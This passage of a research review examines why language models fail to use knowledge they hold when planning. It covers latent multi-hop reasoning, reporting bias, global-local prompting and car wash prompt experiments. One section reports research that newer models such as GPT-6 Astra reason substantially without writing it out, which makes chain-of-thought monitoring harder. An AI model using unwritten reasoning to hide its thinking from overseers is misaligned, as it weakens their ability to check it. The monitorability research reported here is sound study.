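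The experimenters then trained the models to answer simple questions about some of the people and tested them with questions about others. They trained some models to answer directly. They also gave other models examples that stated the relevant fact before the answer, such as "October. Yes" for whether someone was born in an even month. For one set of questions, they assigned an arbitrary "luckiness" score to each of 100 fields of study and asked which of two people had studied the luckier field.

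| Question | People in the training examples | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Was she born in a later month than him? | 10,000 | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% |
| Did she study a luckier subject than him? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

The last row is the most striking because the models knew what people had studied and had learned which subjects were luckier, but could barely combine the two without writing the subjects down. In a larger experiment, even 2.5 million training examples raised the accuracy of direct answers only slightly above guessing. Training on examples with the fact written out also helped little if the model later had to answer directly (55.0%).

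GPT-4 had the same weakness. It gave the right birth date for 99% of about 4,800 celebrities, but when asked whether they were born in an even month and allowed to answer only yes or no, it was right just 50.7% of the time. In the version published two years later, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) report similar failures in GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7.

A likely reason is that each token passes through a fixed series of layers, so a model may retrieve the first fact too late for the remaining layers to use it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models often retrieve an intermediate fact correctly but don't use it in higher layers. Once the model has written "October", the word is part of the text, and the model can use it from the first layer onward.

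This would also explain why models use facts in a prompt more easily than facts in memory. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large models answered questions that required a chain of facts, with their reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts, the models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three facts. When they had to rely on memory, they got 37–64% right for chains of two and at most 12% for chains of four, even though they held every fact.

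If this explanation is right, a model should plan better when it writes down the preconditions before the first step. Listing them after the plan would help only if the model could then revise the plan. Telling a model to answer in one word should make it do worse.

The main objection is that a model may write a fact down and still not use it. In Schmied and colleagues' experiment, Gemma 2 27B calculated the right scores and wrote them out, but then usually pressed a button other than the one with the best score. A model can also reason at length without mentioning the relevant fact.

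#### Newer models can do more without writing

Larger models have already overcome this limitation for some questions, although Allen-Zhu and Li thought they might not. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without writing any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three.

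OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains. One question in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was right 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube instead of naming it, and to 20% when the model also had to work out the river from Albert Einstein's birthplace. The test was informal and used 24 prompts, but the difference between the two models was very large.

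The UK's AI Security Institute tested mathematical reasoning that models do not write out for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take about six minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* gives a similar range of 15–40 minutes, compared with three minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra did so well on many of the tests that its limit was hard to find. To get a figure, the experimenters had to assume it would fail ten imaginary sets of harder tasks.

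In one experiment, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after a competition maths question raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 points. The numbers contained no information about the problem, but they gave the model more tokens to process before it answered. A long planning prompt might therefore improve an answer just because of its length.

Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better text prediction after a model's initial training improves its unwritten reasoning, as do some changes to its architecture. draganover compiled further evidence of the link with prediction in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers more than once. This could let it use a fact retrieved late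 in one pass during the next, though nobody has shown that this is why it does so well.

Small models are still poor at combining two facts without writing anything down. A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

Whether a model can combine two facts also depends on which facts they are. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models failed to combine two invented facts learned in extra training but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that a model could recall 97% of single facts and still fail to combine them. Success depended on whether the people in question had appeared, during initial training, in statements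 that combined facts, such as a sentence about the birth date of somebody's closest friend.

Models' training data presumably covers boiling water in many different contexts, so that knowledge may be much easier for them to use than the birth month of an imaginary person. The biography experiments therefore probably overstate how hard it is for models to use what they know about everyday preconditions.

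This explanation therefore applies less and less to the strongest models, but their progress at combining facts silently may not carry over fully to planning. A question about Belgrade's airport makes clear which facts the model needs. The car wash question doesn't mention where the car is, so the model has to notice that this matters before it can combine that fact with the others.

### Recipes leave out what every cook knows

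People rarely write down what their readers take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme called this *reporting bias* in 2013 and noted that "murdered" appears more often than "breathed" in a large collection of web text, though people breathe all the time. A recipe may end with "serve immediately" and never mention turning off the hob. A model that learned to write recipes from such texts will leave out the same step, even if it has learned from a safety leaflet that people should turn off the hob.

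This explanation fits some of the mistakes in SIMMER well, where models left out steps that recipes seldom mention and did not turn off appliances after the dish was done. But this evidence is indirect. A direct test would compare how often models omit steps that are equally necessary but that recipes mention more or less often.

In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, Kumar and Cohen (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 to find a path between two rooms on an eight-by-eight grid without going through walls. With only the instructions and a map, it never reached the goal by a valid path. With up to 20,000 characters of solved examples, it succeeded 9% of the time. Kumar and Cohen argue that a complete solution shows that a plan works but does not state why each step is allowed. Their examples were in the prompt, not in the training data, but recipes also leave out the reasons for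 their steps.

Models are often right to leave out the obvious. A pasta recipe is worse if it tells the reader to open the packet. Some apparent failures to use knowledge may just be reasonable guesses about what the reader already knows. The explanation also does little to account for the car wash answers. Text about washing cars may rarely say that the car has to be there, but it doesn't recommend leaving the car at home either.

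If models leave out steps because their training text does, telling the model who will follow the plan should help. A recipe "for a robot that does only what is written" should include turning on the hob, because instructions for machines usually spell out such steps. The same prompt should help less with a choice between walking and driving, where the problem is a wrong action rather than a missing one.

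### Rules can be simpler to learn than a policy

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023) proposed a more mathematical explanation in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*. They compared learning a world model from text with learning a *policy*, which gives the next action for every situation and goal. They argued that whichever has the shorter description should be easier to learn accurately from limited data, and that in many domains this is the world model.

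One of their examples is air travel. Suppose there are 1,000 airports, each with direct flights to ten others. It takes about 10 bits to identify an airport, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The world model is a list of direct flights, and its length is

1,000 airports × 10 flights × 10 bits = 100,000 bits.

The policy is a table that gives the next airport for every combination of current location and destination:

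1,000 × 1,000 × 10 bits = 10,000,000 bits.

The table of routes between every pair of airports is 100 times as long as the list of direct flights. Doubling the number of airports would roughly double the list but quadruple the table. A short search program can find a route using only the list, and the program stays the same length however many airports there are. Zhao and colleagues therefore had a language model supply knowledge about the world and suggest promising actions, and used a search program to choose among them.

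This would explain why GPT-4 could write usable PDDL rules, after some corrections, but was bad at solving the same kind of problem itself. It also fits the results from Emami and colleagues, whose models learned to copy efficient plans for up to five blocks but rarely produced a valid plan for ten.

However, the comparison depends on writing the policy as a table. A policy can also be a procedure that looks up the rules and searches for a good action. If *D* is the length of the shortest description, then

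*D*(policy) ≤ *D*(world model) + *D*(search program) + a small constant.

The shortest description of the policy is therefore never much longer than that of the world model. The difficulty is running this procedure, which takes many steps of computation. A model that has to answer immediately may need something like the table, while a model that reasons first can carry out the search in its chain of thought. This may be partly why reasoning models plan so much better.

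The argument also depends on size, so it barely applies to very small problems. The car wash question has two actions and one relevant rule. A policy for it would be about as short as the rule, so models that fail on it must fail for another reason.

If this argument is right, it should help to prompt the model for rules and states first, then search through them with either a conventional planner or the model's own reasoning. The benefit should grow with the length of the plan. Asking for the rules without leaving room for a search should help much less.

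### Plans retrieved from memory

The explanations so far assume that the model has knowledge it could use, but in 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and colleagues at Arizona State University argued that language models cannot plan on their own. In their view, a model has a lot of approximate knowledge about actions but lacks the separate ability to combine it into a plan that works. They describe what looks like planning as approximate retrieval, in which the model produces something similar to plans in its training data.

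The strongest form of this view suggests that there may be no gap between what a model knows and what it uses to plan. Suppose a model was trained on the statement that pasta goes into boiling water and on thousands of pasta recipes. When asked about the precondition, it reproduces something like the statement, and when asked for a plan, it reproduces something like the recipes. It doesn't compare the precondition with the state of the pot in either case. Such a model has no working ability to check a plan that a prompt could bring out, though its two outputs may contradict each other and so look like a failure to use knowledge.

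Good evidence supported this at the time. When Kambhampati's group replaced the words in block-stacking problems with unrelated ones but kept the logic the same, GPT-4 solved hardly any of them. Kumar and Cohen summarise later work by Stechly and colleagues as finding that the gains from a chain of thought were brittle and did not extend beyond surface patterns, and that models were unreliable at checking their own plans. The practical advice was to have a model propose plans and an outside program check them.

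Results since 2025 have refuted the general claim that language models cannot plan. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did nearly as well with meaningless names as with ordinary ones, so familiar words can't explain its success. GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one task, and it is hard to see how it could have retrieved a plan that long.

The 2024 argument was mostly about models that answered without long reasoning. Reasoning models may be a different kind of system, because their training rewards correct answers and they can try many possibilities before answering. The argument may still apply to today's models that answer without long reasoning. DeepSeek V3, which does not reason at length by default, produced valid paths only 16% of the time in Kumar and Cohen's grid, even though the prompt described all the walls. But Kumar and Cohen suspect that the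 model fails to consistently access the rules in its prompt, which is closer to a knowing-doing gap than to a lack of knowledge.

The results from the SafetyALFRED kitchens also count against the strong version. Qwen 3 VL 32B dealt with most microwave hazards once it had a report from a copy of itself, so it must have had knowledge it could use under the right conditions. But it did worse on some other hazards when it had the report, which is closer to what a sceptic would expect.

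The sceptical view is still a useful warning that a prompt may improve a recipe just by leading the model to imitate more careful recipes, without making it check each precondition. The test with pasta that softens in cold water would help show which is happening.

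## How global-local prompting works and what it was shown to do

Xie and colleagues call their procedure for drawing out GPT-4's knowledge *global-local prompting*. They wanted plans with a lot of action chaining, so much of the procedure removes steps and plans that have too little of it. The "local" stages apply to individual steps, and the final "global" stage compares whole plans.

### The five stages

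In stage 1, Xie and colleagues ask GPT-4 for the steps of a task. They tell it that the steps must depend strongly on each other and take place in a specific setting, but they don't mention preconditions. Suppose GPT-4 gives a plan for cooking pasta that leaves out turning the burner on: fill the pot with water, put the pot on the burner, lay the table, add the pasta, wait ten minutes, turn off the burner and drain the pot, grate some cheese.

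In stage 2, GPT-4 discards steps that seem isolated from the rest, using a few solved examples as a guide. If the remaining steps don't form a coherent plan, it may add new ones. In the example, it discards "lay the table". It may also add "turn on the burner and wait for the boil", because the water is still cold.

In stage 3, GPT-4 infers all the preconditions and effects of each step independently. Xie and colleagues tell it that a step's preconditions need not be identical to the effects of the previous step, which should discourage it from inventing conditions just to link the steps. GPT-4 now writes that the water must be boiling before the pasta goes in.

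Stage 4 uses three prompts. GPT-4 first picks out steps whose preconditions and effects are barely related to those of other steps. Here it picks "grate some cheese", which requires a block of cheese and produces grated cheese that no other step uses. GPT-4 then rewrites the preconditions and effects of these steps to make them "more dependent" on the others. Finally, it sorts the steps by whether they now look connected, and some of the unconnected ones are dropped. An accurate rewrite can't connect the cheese to the boiling water, so the cheese step is dropped.

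In stage 5, GPT-4 lists the preconditions that match no effect anywhere in the plan and the effects that match no precondition. The experimenters calculate the percentage of unmatched items and remove the 5% of plans with the highest percentages. In the finished pasta plan, the unmatched items are in italics:

| Step | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Fill the pot with water | Pot is empty | Water in pot |
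| Put the pot on the burner | *Pot on counter* | Pot on burner |
| Turn on the burner and wait for the boil | Water in pot; pot on burner; burner off | *Burner on*; water boiling |
| Tip in the pasta | Water boiling; *pasta in packet* | Pasta in boiling water |
| Wait ten minutes | Pasta in boiling water | Cooked pasta in pot |
| Turn off the burner and drain the pot | Cooked pasta in pot | Burner off; pot empty; *drained pasta in colander* |

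Four of the 18 items are unmatched (22%), including the drained pasta, the goal of the plan. Even a perfect plan will have some unmatched items, because it has to start from something and produce something. If GPT-4 had not added the boiling step in stage 2, seven of 13 items would be unmatched (54%), so the score can reveal a missing step. But in a plan of 20 steps, one gap would change the percentage much less, and the 5% cut would probably not remove the plan.

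### Which stages draw out knowledge

Only stage 3 prompts GPT-4 to state what actions require and what they change. Stage 2 may also draw out some knowledge when GPT-4 adds a missing step. Discarding steps and removing the worst plans only select from what GPT-4 has already written.

Choosing among a model's answers can improve results a lot by itself. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models did well on planning and reasoning tasks, without any critique, if they made many guesses and a reliable checking program picked out a correct one. A better collection of plans is therefore weak evidence that a prompt has made a model use more of what it knows.

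In the stage 4 rewriting, GPT-4 may supply a real precondition that it had left out, or it may invent one to satisfy the request. For example, it could write that a cook must drain the pasta before grating the cheese. The cheese step would then look connected, although a cook can grate cheese at any time.

The order of the stages is a more serious problem. GPT-4 writes down the preconditions in stage 3, but no prompt after stage 2 asks it to add steps. If it left out the step that boils the water, it may correctly write in stage 3 that the pasta needs boiling water, but in stage 4 it might just change the effect of "put the pot on the burner" to "water is boiling". The plan would then look well connected even though no step in it boils the water before the pasta goes in.

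Stage 5 also ignores the order of the steps, because a precondition counts as matched if *any* effect in the plan matches it. If the pasta went in before the water boiled, the plan would still score 22%, although a validator would reject it. The pasta plan also gets credit for "pot is empty", a precondition of the first step, because draining the pot at the end empties it.

This matters to anyone who wants to use the procedure to get better plans, though not much for Xie and colleagues' purpose of collecting training data about actions.

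### Can a model judge its own chaining?

Four of the five stages rely on GPT-4 to judge how steps depend on each other, and other tests suggest that it was not very good at this. In *CaT-BENCH*, Lal, Cohen and colleagues (2024) asked models 2,840 questions about 57 recipes, such as whether one step must happen before another. GPT-4 Turbo was right on 81% of the questions about dependent steps but only 39% of those about independent steps, so it usually said that order mattered when it did not. A model with this bias would keep too many isolated steps.

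The bias was weaker when the model also had to explain its answer, which raised the figure from 39% to 59%. Solved examples also helped, at least for GPT-4o, and Xie and colleagues provide examples in the stages that discard steps.

GPT-4 was also poor at finding mistakes in its own plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) had it write and check plans for stacking blocks. GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were invalid. Its success rate rose from 40% to 55% when it checked and revised its own plans, and to 88% when a validator did the checking instead.

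Newer models may still be better at writing everyday plans than at checking them. *StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced one step in each of 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow with a step from another procedure, and asked models to find the wrong step. GPT-5.6 Sol found it 66.5% of the time. When the same model wrote whole procedures, a judge model found no critical failure in 92.1% of them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because the judge model agreed with most human raters in only 82.5% of test cases. But they are a reason to doubt that a model will catch most of the mistakes when it reviews its own plan.

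### What the human raters found

Xie and colleagues ran the procedure thousands of times and got more than 2,000 plans, averaging about 20 steps. They then hired people online to rate random samples of the plans. The last column of this table is not from the paper. It gives a standard 95% confidence interval calculated from the sample size.

| What the raters judged | Sample | Share who agreed | 95% interval |
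|---|---|---|---|
| The action's preconditions and effects are reasonable | 30 actions | 93% | 79–98% |
| The plan is well chained, with at most two isolated steps | 30 plans | 87% | 70–95% |
| The discarded step was isolated | 30 steps | 73% | 56–86% |
| The removed plan was clearly less chained than a kept one | 30 pairs | 80% | 63–90% |

(The percentages are shares of the samples. For the actions, at least three of five raters had to agree.)

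The 93% suggests that GPT-4 knew a lot about everyday preconditions. However, it was measured after rewriting and filtering, so it may be higher than GPT-4's accuracy when simply asked. Raters could also miss that a list is incomplete. They might well accept "pasta in packet; pot on burner" as the preconditions for tipping in the pasta without noticing that boiling water is missing.

The 73% means that eight of the 30 discarded steps were connected to the rest of the plan. If another step needed one of these eight, GPT-4 left a gap in the plan by removing it. The raters never judged whether any of the plans would work.

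### Training two small models on the data

Xie and colleagues used the collection to train two copies of FLAN-T5-large, an open model from Google that is far smaller than GPT-4. One copy learned to predict an action's preconditions and the other its effects. Each received only the action, without the rest of the plan.

To turn these predictions into a world model, they used GPT-4 to compare them with a list of plain-English facts about the current state. GPT-4 checks whether the facts satisfy all the predicted preconditions. After an action, it finds the facts that contradict the predicted effects, and the system deletes those facts and adds the effects to the list.

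The experimenters also trained models on data made without stages 2 and 4, and on data made without stage 5:

| Test | Full procedure | Without stages 2 and 4 | Without stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting preconditions (F1) | 65.67 | 58.57 | 60.53 |
| Predicting effects (F1) | 61.43 | 55.03 | 58.51 |
| Judging whether an action is possible (accuracy, %) | 81.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| Predicting changes to the state (F1) | 56.05 | 49.73 | 53.43 |

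F1 scores a prediction from 0 to 100 by how many words it shares with the reference answer. It is a crude measure of whether a precondition is right. "The water is cold" scores 75 against "the water is boiling" because three of the four words match.

Human raters, whose judgments are more informative here, accepted 77% of the predicted preconditions, 70% of the predicted effects and 63% of the predicted state changes, again from samples of 30. These figures measure how well the small models learned from GPT-4's data, so they are weak evidence of what GPT-4 itself knew.

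The full procedure did best on every measure, but the differences in accuracy are uncertain. The test had 200 cases, half of them possible actions. The full procedure got nine more right than the version without stage 5 and 14 more than the version without stages 2 and 4. The nine-case difference could be reliable if the versions mostly failed on the same cases, but it could easily be chance if they failed on different ones. Xie and colleagues don't report how much the failures overlapped, and they don't report any repeated training runs.

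#### Did the test data favour the full procedure?

GPT-4 also wrote the test plans, and it is unclear from the paper whether these were discarded, rewritten and filtered in the same way as the training data. If they were, the full procedure had an unfair advantage, because its models trained on data that resembled the test. A model trained on unfiltered plans could describe an action's preconditions correctly and still lose points for wording them differently from GPT-4's plans after stage 4.

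One result suggests that something other than data quality affected the scores. Leaving out stage 5 only puts back the worst 5% of plans, so about 95% of the training data should be the same, yet the F1 score for preconditions fell by more than five points. GPT-4 had judged the restored plans to be poorly connected but not necessarily wrong, so they seem unlikely to explain such a large drop. Random variation between training runs or a different test set for each version might explain it.

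The test of possible actions has another weakness. To work out each plan's starting state, the experimenters assumed that any precondition matching no effect in the plan was true at the start. If a recipe leaves out the step of boiling the water, "water is boiling" matches no effect, so the water counts as boiling from the start and the recipe looks fine. The test therefore hides the same type of mistake that made Xie and colleagues think GPT-4 wasn't applying its knowledge.

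#### Could a planner use the result?

Xie and colleagues also asked whether their models would be useful for planning. They took 200 new actions and checked whether each predicted precondition matched an effect of some action in the collection. All the preconditions matched for 83.5% of the actions, and they calculated that each of these actions could be made possible in 9.7 ways on average.

This overcounts achievable actions because it checks each precondition separately. For example, an action that requires a pot to be empty and to contain boiling water would count as achievable if one action empties a pot and another boils water, although both conditions can't be true at once. The 9.7 comes from multiplying the number of matches for each precondition, so it also includes impossible combinations. Nobody used the models to produce a plan.

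More accurate predictions might not have led to much better plans anyway. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a small model to predict what would happen after each action in a simulated household. For comparison, they trained a second copy on outcomes that belonged to other actions. The first copy predicted 57% of outcomes correctly and the second 27%. But the two copies succeeded in 37% and 35% of their attempts at household tasks, up from 11% before training, so most of the improvement did not depend on learning the right outcomes.

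### The missing comparison

Xie and colleagues did not compare plans that GPT-4 wrote directly with plans it wrote after global-local prompting, so their results don't show that the prompting makes GPT-4 apply its knowledge. Their ablations compare different ways of preparing training data, and every version includes stage 3, which draws out the preconditions. They tested only cooking. The paper shows that GPT-4 can produce a useful collection of preconditions and effects, but it doesn't measure the knowing-doing gap or any reduction in it.

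Xie and colleagues presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in January 2025, and later papers have mostly cited it in passing. *WMLLM* (2026) mentions it as one of several approaches that train models to predict the effects of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) and *Text2World* (2025), a benchmark for writing formal planning rules, list it in their references. None of them tests whether the five stages improve a plan.

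The closest thing to such a test comes from Google DeepMind. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write plans for stacking three to seven blocks and then check its own work. For each action, it had to state the preconditions, verify that they held and write down the resulting state. If it found a mistake, it wrote a new plan, up to ten times. A validator scored the first and last plans for 1,000 problems:

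| What the checking prompt contained | First plan valid | Last plan valid |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the domain and instructions to check preconditions | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Instructions to check preconditions, without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only a request to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only a request to verify the plan by reasoning about it | 56.1% | 57.5% |

The second row is the most relevant because the checking prompt did not contain the rules, so Gemini had to supply the preconditions itself. Checking the plan against them raised its success rate by 18 points, while a general request to verify the plan raised it by about one point. This is good evidence that a model can violate a precondition when it writes a plan and then find the mistake when it has to go through the preconditions one by one.

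This result doesn't fully support Xie and colleagues' observation. Gemini's planning prompt included the rules it broke, whereas GPT-4 had to remember that pasta needs boiling water. Block stacking is also among the best-known problems in the planning literature. Gemini made more attempts when it checked preconditions, because with the general request it approved most plans straight away. Some of the 18 points may come from those extra attempts.

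### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would need everyday tasks with a hidden PDDL model, so that a validator can check the plans. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* has 50 such tasks, which it presents to language models in ordinary English. But its descriptions include each action's requirements, which would have to be removed so that the language model has to supply them from its own knowledge.

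The same model would then attempt every task in four ways:

| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Writes a plan |
| Preconditions | Writes a plan, lists the preconditions and effects of each step, then revises the plan |
| Plain revision | Writes and revises a plan in the same number of calls and at similar length, with no mention of preconditions |
| Selection | Writes several plans and keeps the one with the fewest unmatched preconditions |

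If listing preconditions led to more valid plans than plain revision, the improvement couldn't be due just to a second attempt or a longer response. If selection did equally well, we wouldn't need to suppose that the list changed how the model plans. Any plan a procedure throws away should count as a failure, since removing bad plans raises the share of valid ones among the rest.

The experimenters would ask the model, in a separate conversation, what each action requires. They could then find the direct plans that break a precondition the model stated correctly, and count how many of these plans the list of preconditions fixes.

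Detecting an improvement can take many tasks. In the 50-task test, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's success rate on the 40 solvable tasks from 57.5% to 77.5%, but even this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. If a prompt repaired 15% of all plans and broke another 5% that had been valid, an experiment with only that one comparison would need about 155 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

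Writing a PDDL model for every recipe would be slow. For tasks that nobody has formalised, it would be faster to have a judge model check the plans. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) trained one to look for any failure that would stop a written procedure from achieving its goal, such as selling a share in a flat without the required 30-day wait. It agreed with human raters 80.5% of the time, so it could detect a large improvement but might miss a small one. The tasks would also have to be difficult, because a prompt can repair few plans if the model already writes acceptable ones for 92% of tasks, as GPT-5.6 Sol seems to on wikiHow.

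## Prompts that make the model state the goal or the conditions first

In global-local prompting, GPT-4 lists the preconditions after it has written the steps, so the plan can still lack a step it needs. A simpler approach is to have the model write the goal, or the conditions the task depends on, before it writes the plan.

This can work because a language model is *autoregressive*, meaning that it chooses each token based on all the tokens so far, including those it has just written. The probability of a text *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ is

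P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = P(*x*₁) × P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁).

If a model writes "the water must be boiling before the pasta goes in", that sentence becomes part of the input for everything it writes afterwards, as if the user had typed it.

How much this helps depends on whether the model writes the right fact and whether it then follows it. Let *w* be the probability that it writes the fact, *f* the probability of a good plan if it does, and *n* the probability of a good plan if it doesn't. Then

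P(good plan) = *w* × *f* + (1 − *w*) × *n*.

Suppose *w* is 20%, *f* is 95% and *n* is 30%. The model then writes a good plan 43% of the time. If a prompt raises *w* to 90% and changes nothing else, the model writes a good plan 88.5% of the time. But if *f* is barely higher than *n*, getting the model to write the fact hardly improves its plans.

### Recalling facts before answering

In an early use of this idea, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had OpenAI's GPT-3 write up to 20 statements about a question. They put each statement in front of the question, had a second model answer every version, and kept the answer that model gave the highest probability. Asked whether part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others, the second model answered yes with certainty. With GPT-3's statement "The player with the lowest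 score wins" in front of the question, it answered no with equal certainty.

The method raised the accuracy of T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, by 7 to 10 points on three tests of common sense. This is weak evidence of unused knowledge, because GPT-3 was about 16 times as large and may have supplied facts that T5 lacked. Better evidence is that GPT-3 itself improved by 9% on questions about numbers when given its own statements. Extra text alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit, because on the same questions random sentences from GPT-3 raised T5's score by one point, while relevant statements raised it by more than ten.

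A statement that the model writes first can also lead it to a wrong answer. Of the statements that changed a right answer to a wrong one and that raters judged harmful, 86% were false.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Rumination for Pre-trained Language Models*, started from a mismatch similar to one Xie and colleagues later noticed. A model could complete "a carnivore is a …" with "predator", but when asked what a carnivorous bird is likely to be, it chose "prey". The paper's main method starts with the words "As far as I know" followed by a blank, but most of the method is training. The researchers take the model's activations at the blank, feed them into extra parts of the network, and train those parts on the task.

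For GPT-3 they used only prompts. The model recalled some facts, and they then told it to answer according to those facts. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Direct answer | Recalled facts added | Facts added, with an instruction to use them | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 44.8 | 55.3 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.6 | 47.8 | 54.0 | 48.0 |
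| Social IQa (social situations) | 30.2 | 36.7 | 42.3 | 51.3 |

Telling GPT-3 to use the facts added another five or six points on each test, which suggests that it had not been using some of the facts it had just written. Even with the instruction, GPT-3 had recalled a helpful fact in 24% of its remaining errors on OpenBookQA and 18% of those on CommonsenseQA, so *f* was well below 100% for this model.

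### Six prompts for the car wash

Most of these questions test a fact, but the car wash question is closer to planning because the model has to infer what the goal requires. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the 100-metre version with six different prompts, 20 times each.

The most important component was STAR (Situation, Task, Action, Result), a format that job candidates use to structure interview answers. Jo had the model describe the situation, say what needed to be accomplished, choose an action that would achieve it, and give the outcome. Other prompts gave the model the role of an expert adviser, or facts about a user named Sarah, who was at home with her 2022 Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The fullest prompt also included background notes, such as the car being dirty after a road trip.

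| Prompt | "Drive" at first | 95% interval | Corrected after a follow-up question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0–16% | 19 of 20 |
| Role | 0 of 20 (0%) | 0–16% | 20 of 20 |
| Role and user facts | 6 of 20 (30%) | 15–52% | 14 of 14 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 (85%) | 64–95% | 2 of 3 |
| Role, STAR and user facts | 19 of 20 (95%) | 76–99% | 0 of 1 |
| Everything, with background notes | 20 of 20 (100%) | 84–100% | – |

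The jump from 0% to 85% is far too large to be chance, and longer answers don't explain it. With the role alone, the model took about as long to respond as it did with STAR (a median of 7.6 seconds against 7.9), but it never answered correctly. The gains from 85% to 95% and from 95% to 100% are much less certain. Jo credits the user facts with ten percentage points and the background notes with five, but these are differences of two trials and one trial.

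Jo's conclusion that structure matters more than information goes too far. Jo argues that the user facts gave the model "everything it needed" and it still failed 70% of the time. But those facts included the car's location without the condition that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed there. A fairer comparison would have added that condition to the prompt.

#### What the model wrote after "Task"

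Jo traces the effect of STAR to its Task line. In one version, the model wrote that the task was to get the car to the car wash, and then recommended driving. In another, it wrote "Get yourself and your car to the car wash efficiently", and then recommended walking. According to Jo, the car was the line's main subject in all 17 successful trials, and the person was the main subject in all three failures.

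In the formula, *w* was 85%, *f* was 100% and *n* was zero. The pattern is striking, but Jo apparently sorted the Task lines knowing which answers had been right, and identifying a line's "main subject" takes some judgement. The pattern also doesn't show that the Task line caused the answer, because a model that was already likely to answer "walk" might have been more likely to write about the person.

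An experimenter could settle this by writing the Task line for the model and letting it continue. Okcu and colleagues did something similar in their grid world, where text inserted into the model's reasoning largely determined its next move. Their result makes Jo's explanation plausible.

In the failed Task line, the model wrote that the car has to get to the car wash, then ignored this condition when it answered. In about one in ten of the failures across all the prompts, the model similarly acknowledged that the car had to be there and then recommended walking. A prompt therefore needs to make the model state a goal it can act on, not just mention the car.

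#### Correcting a wrong answer

After each wrong or unclear answer, Jo asked the leading follow-up question. With the bare question or the role alone, the model corrected itself 95–100% of the time. After the four wrong STAR answers, including the one failure with user facts, it did so only twice. Jo suggests that a structured wrong answer is harder to correct because the model has already written a coherent argument for walking, and later text tends to agree with earlier text.

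This fits the mechanism, which works equally well for wrong and right statements, but four cases are very few. If Jo is right, a user should correct the Task line ("the task is to get the car there") instead of asking the model to reconsider its conclusion.

#### Would it still recommend walking to buy a voucher?

The experiment used one question and one model, which is now more than a year old. Jo never asked about an errand for which walking is right, such as buying a gift voucher, so every trial had the same right answer. Li and colleagues used paired questions and found that prompts of this type rarely improve selectivity.

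### The same instructions in a longer prompt

Jo became interested in STAR through InterviewMate, a job interview coaching system whose prompt includes it. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested whether STAR still worked inside the system's full prompt of more than 60 lines, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its thinking mode off.

With the original short prompt, the model said "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat run. With the full prompt, it said "drive" in none of 20 trials for one user profile and six of 20 for another. Jo withdrew the earlier study's suggestion that its results supported InterviewMate's design.

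Jo's explanation is that other instructions in the full prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", push the model to answer before it reasons. In one response from a separate test, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the STAR steps, stated that the car had to be there, and finally recommended driving.

That response illustrates the problem well, but it may not be typical. If the reasoning had only come too late, most of the answers should still have mentioned the condition. Jo found that none of the 20 answers with the first profile did. The full prompt also recommended answers of 30–60 words, so the model may have skipped the STAR steps or shortened them until they were useless. The two prompts differ in so many ways that the experiment can't separate these explanations.

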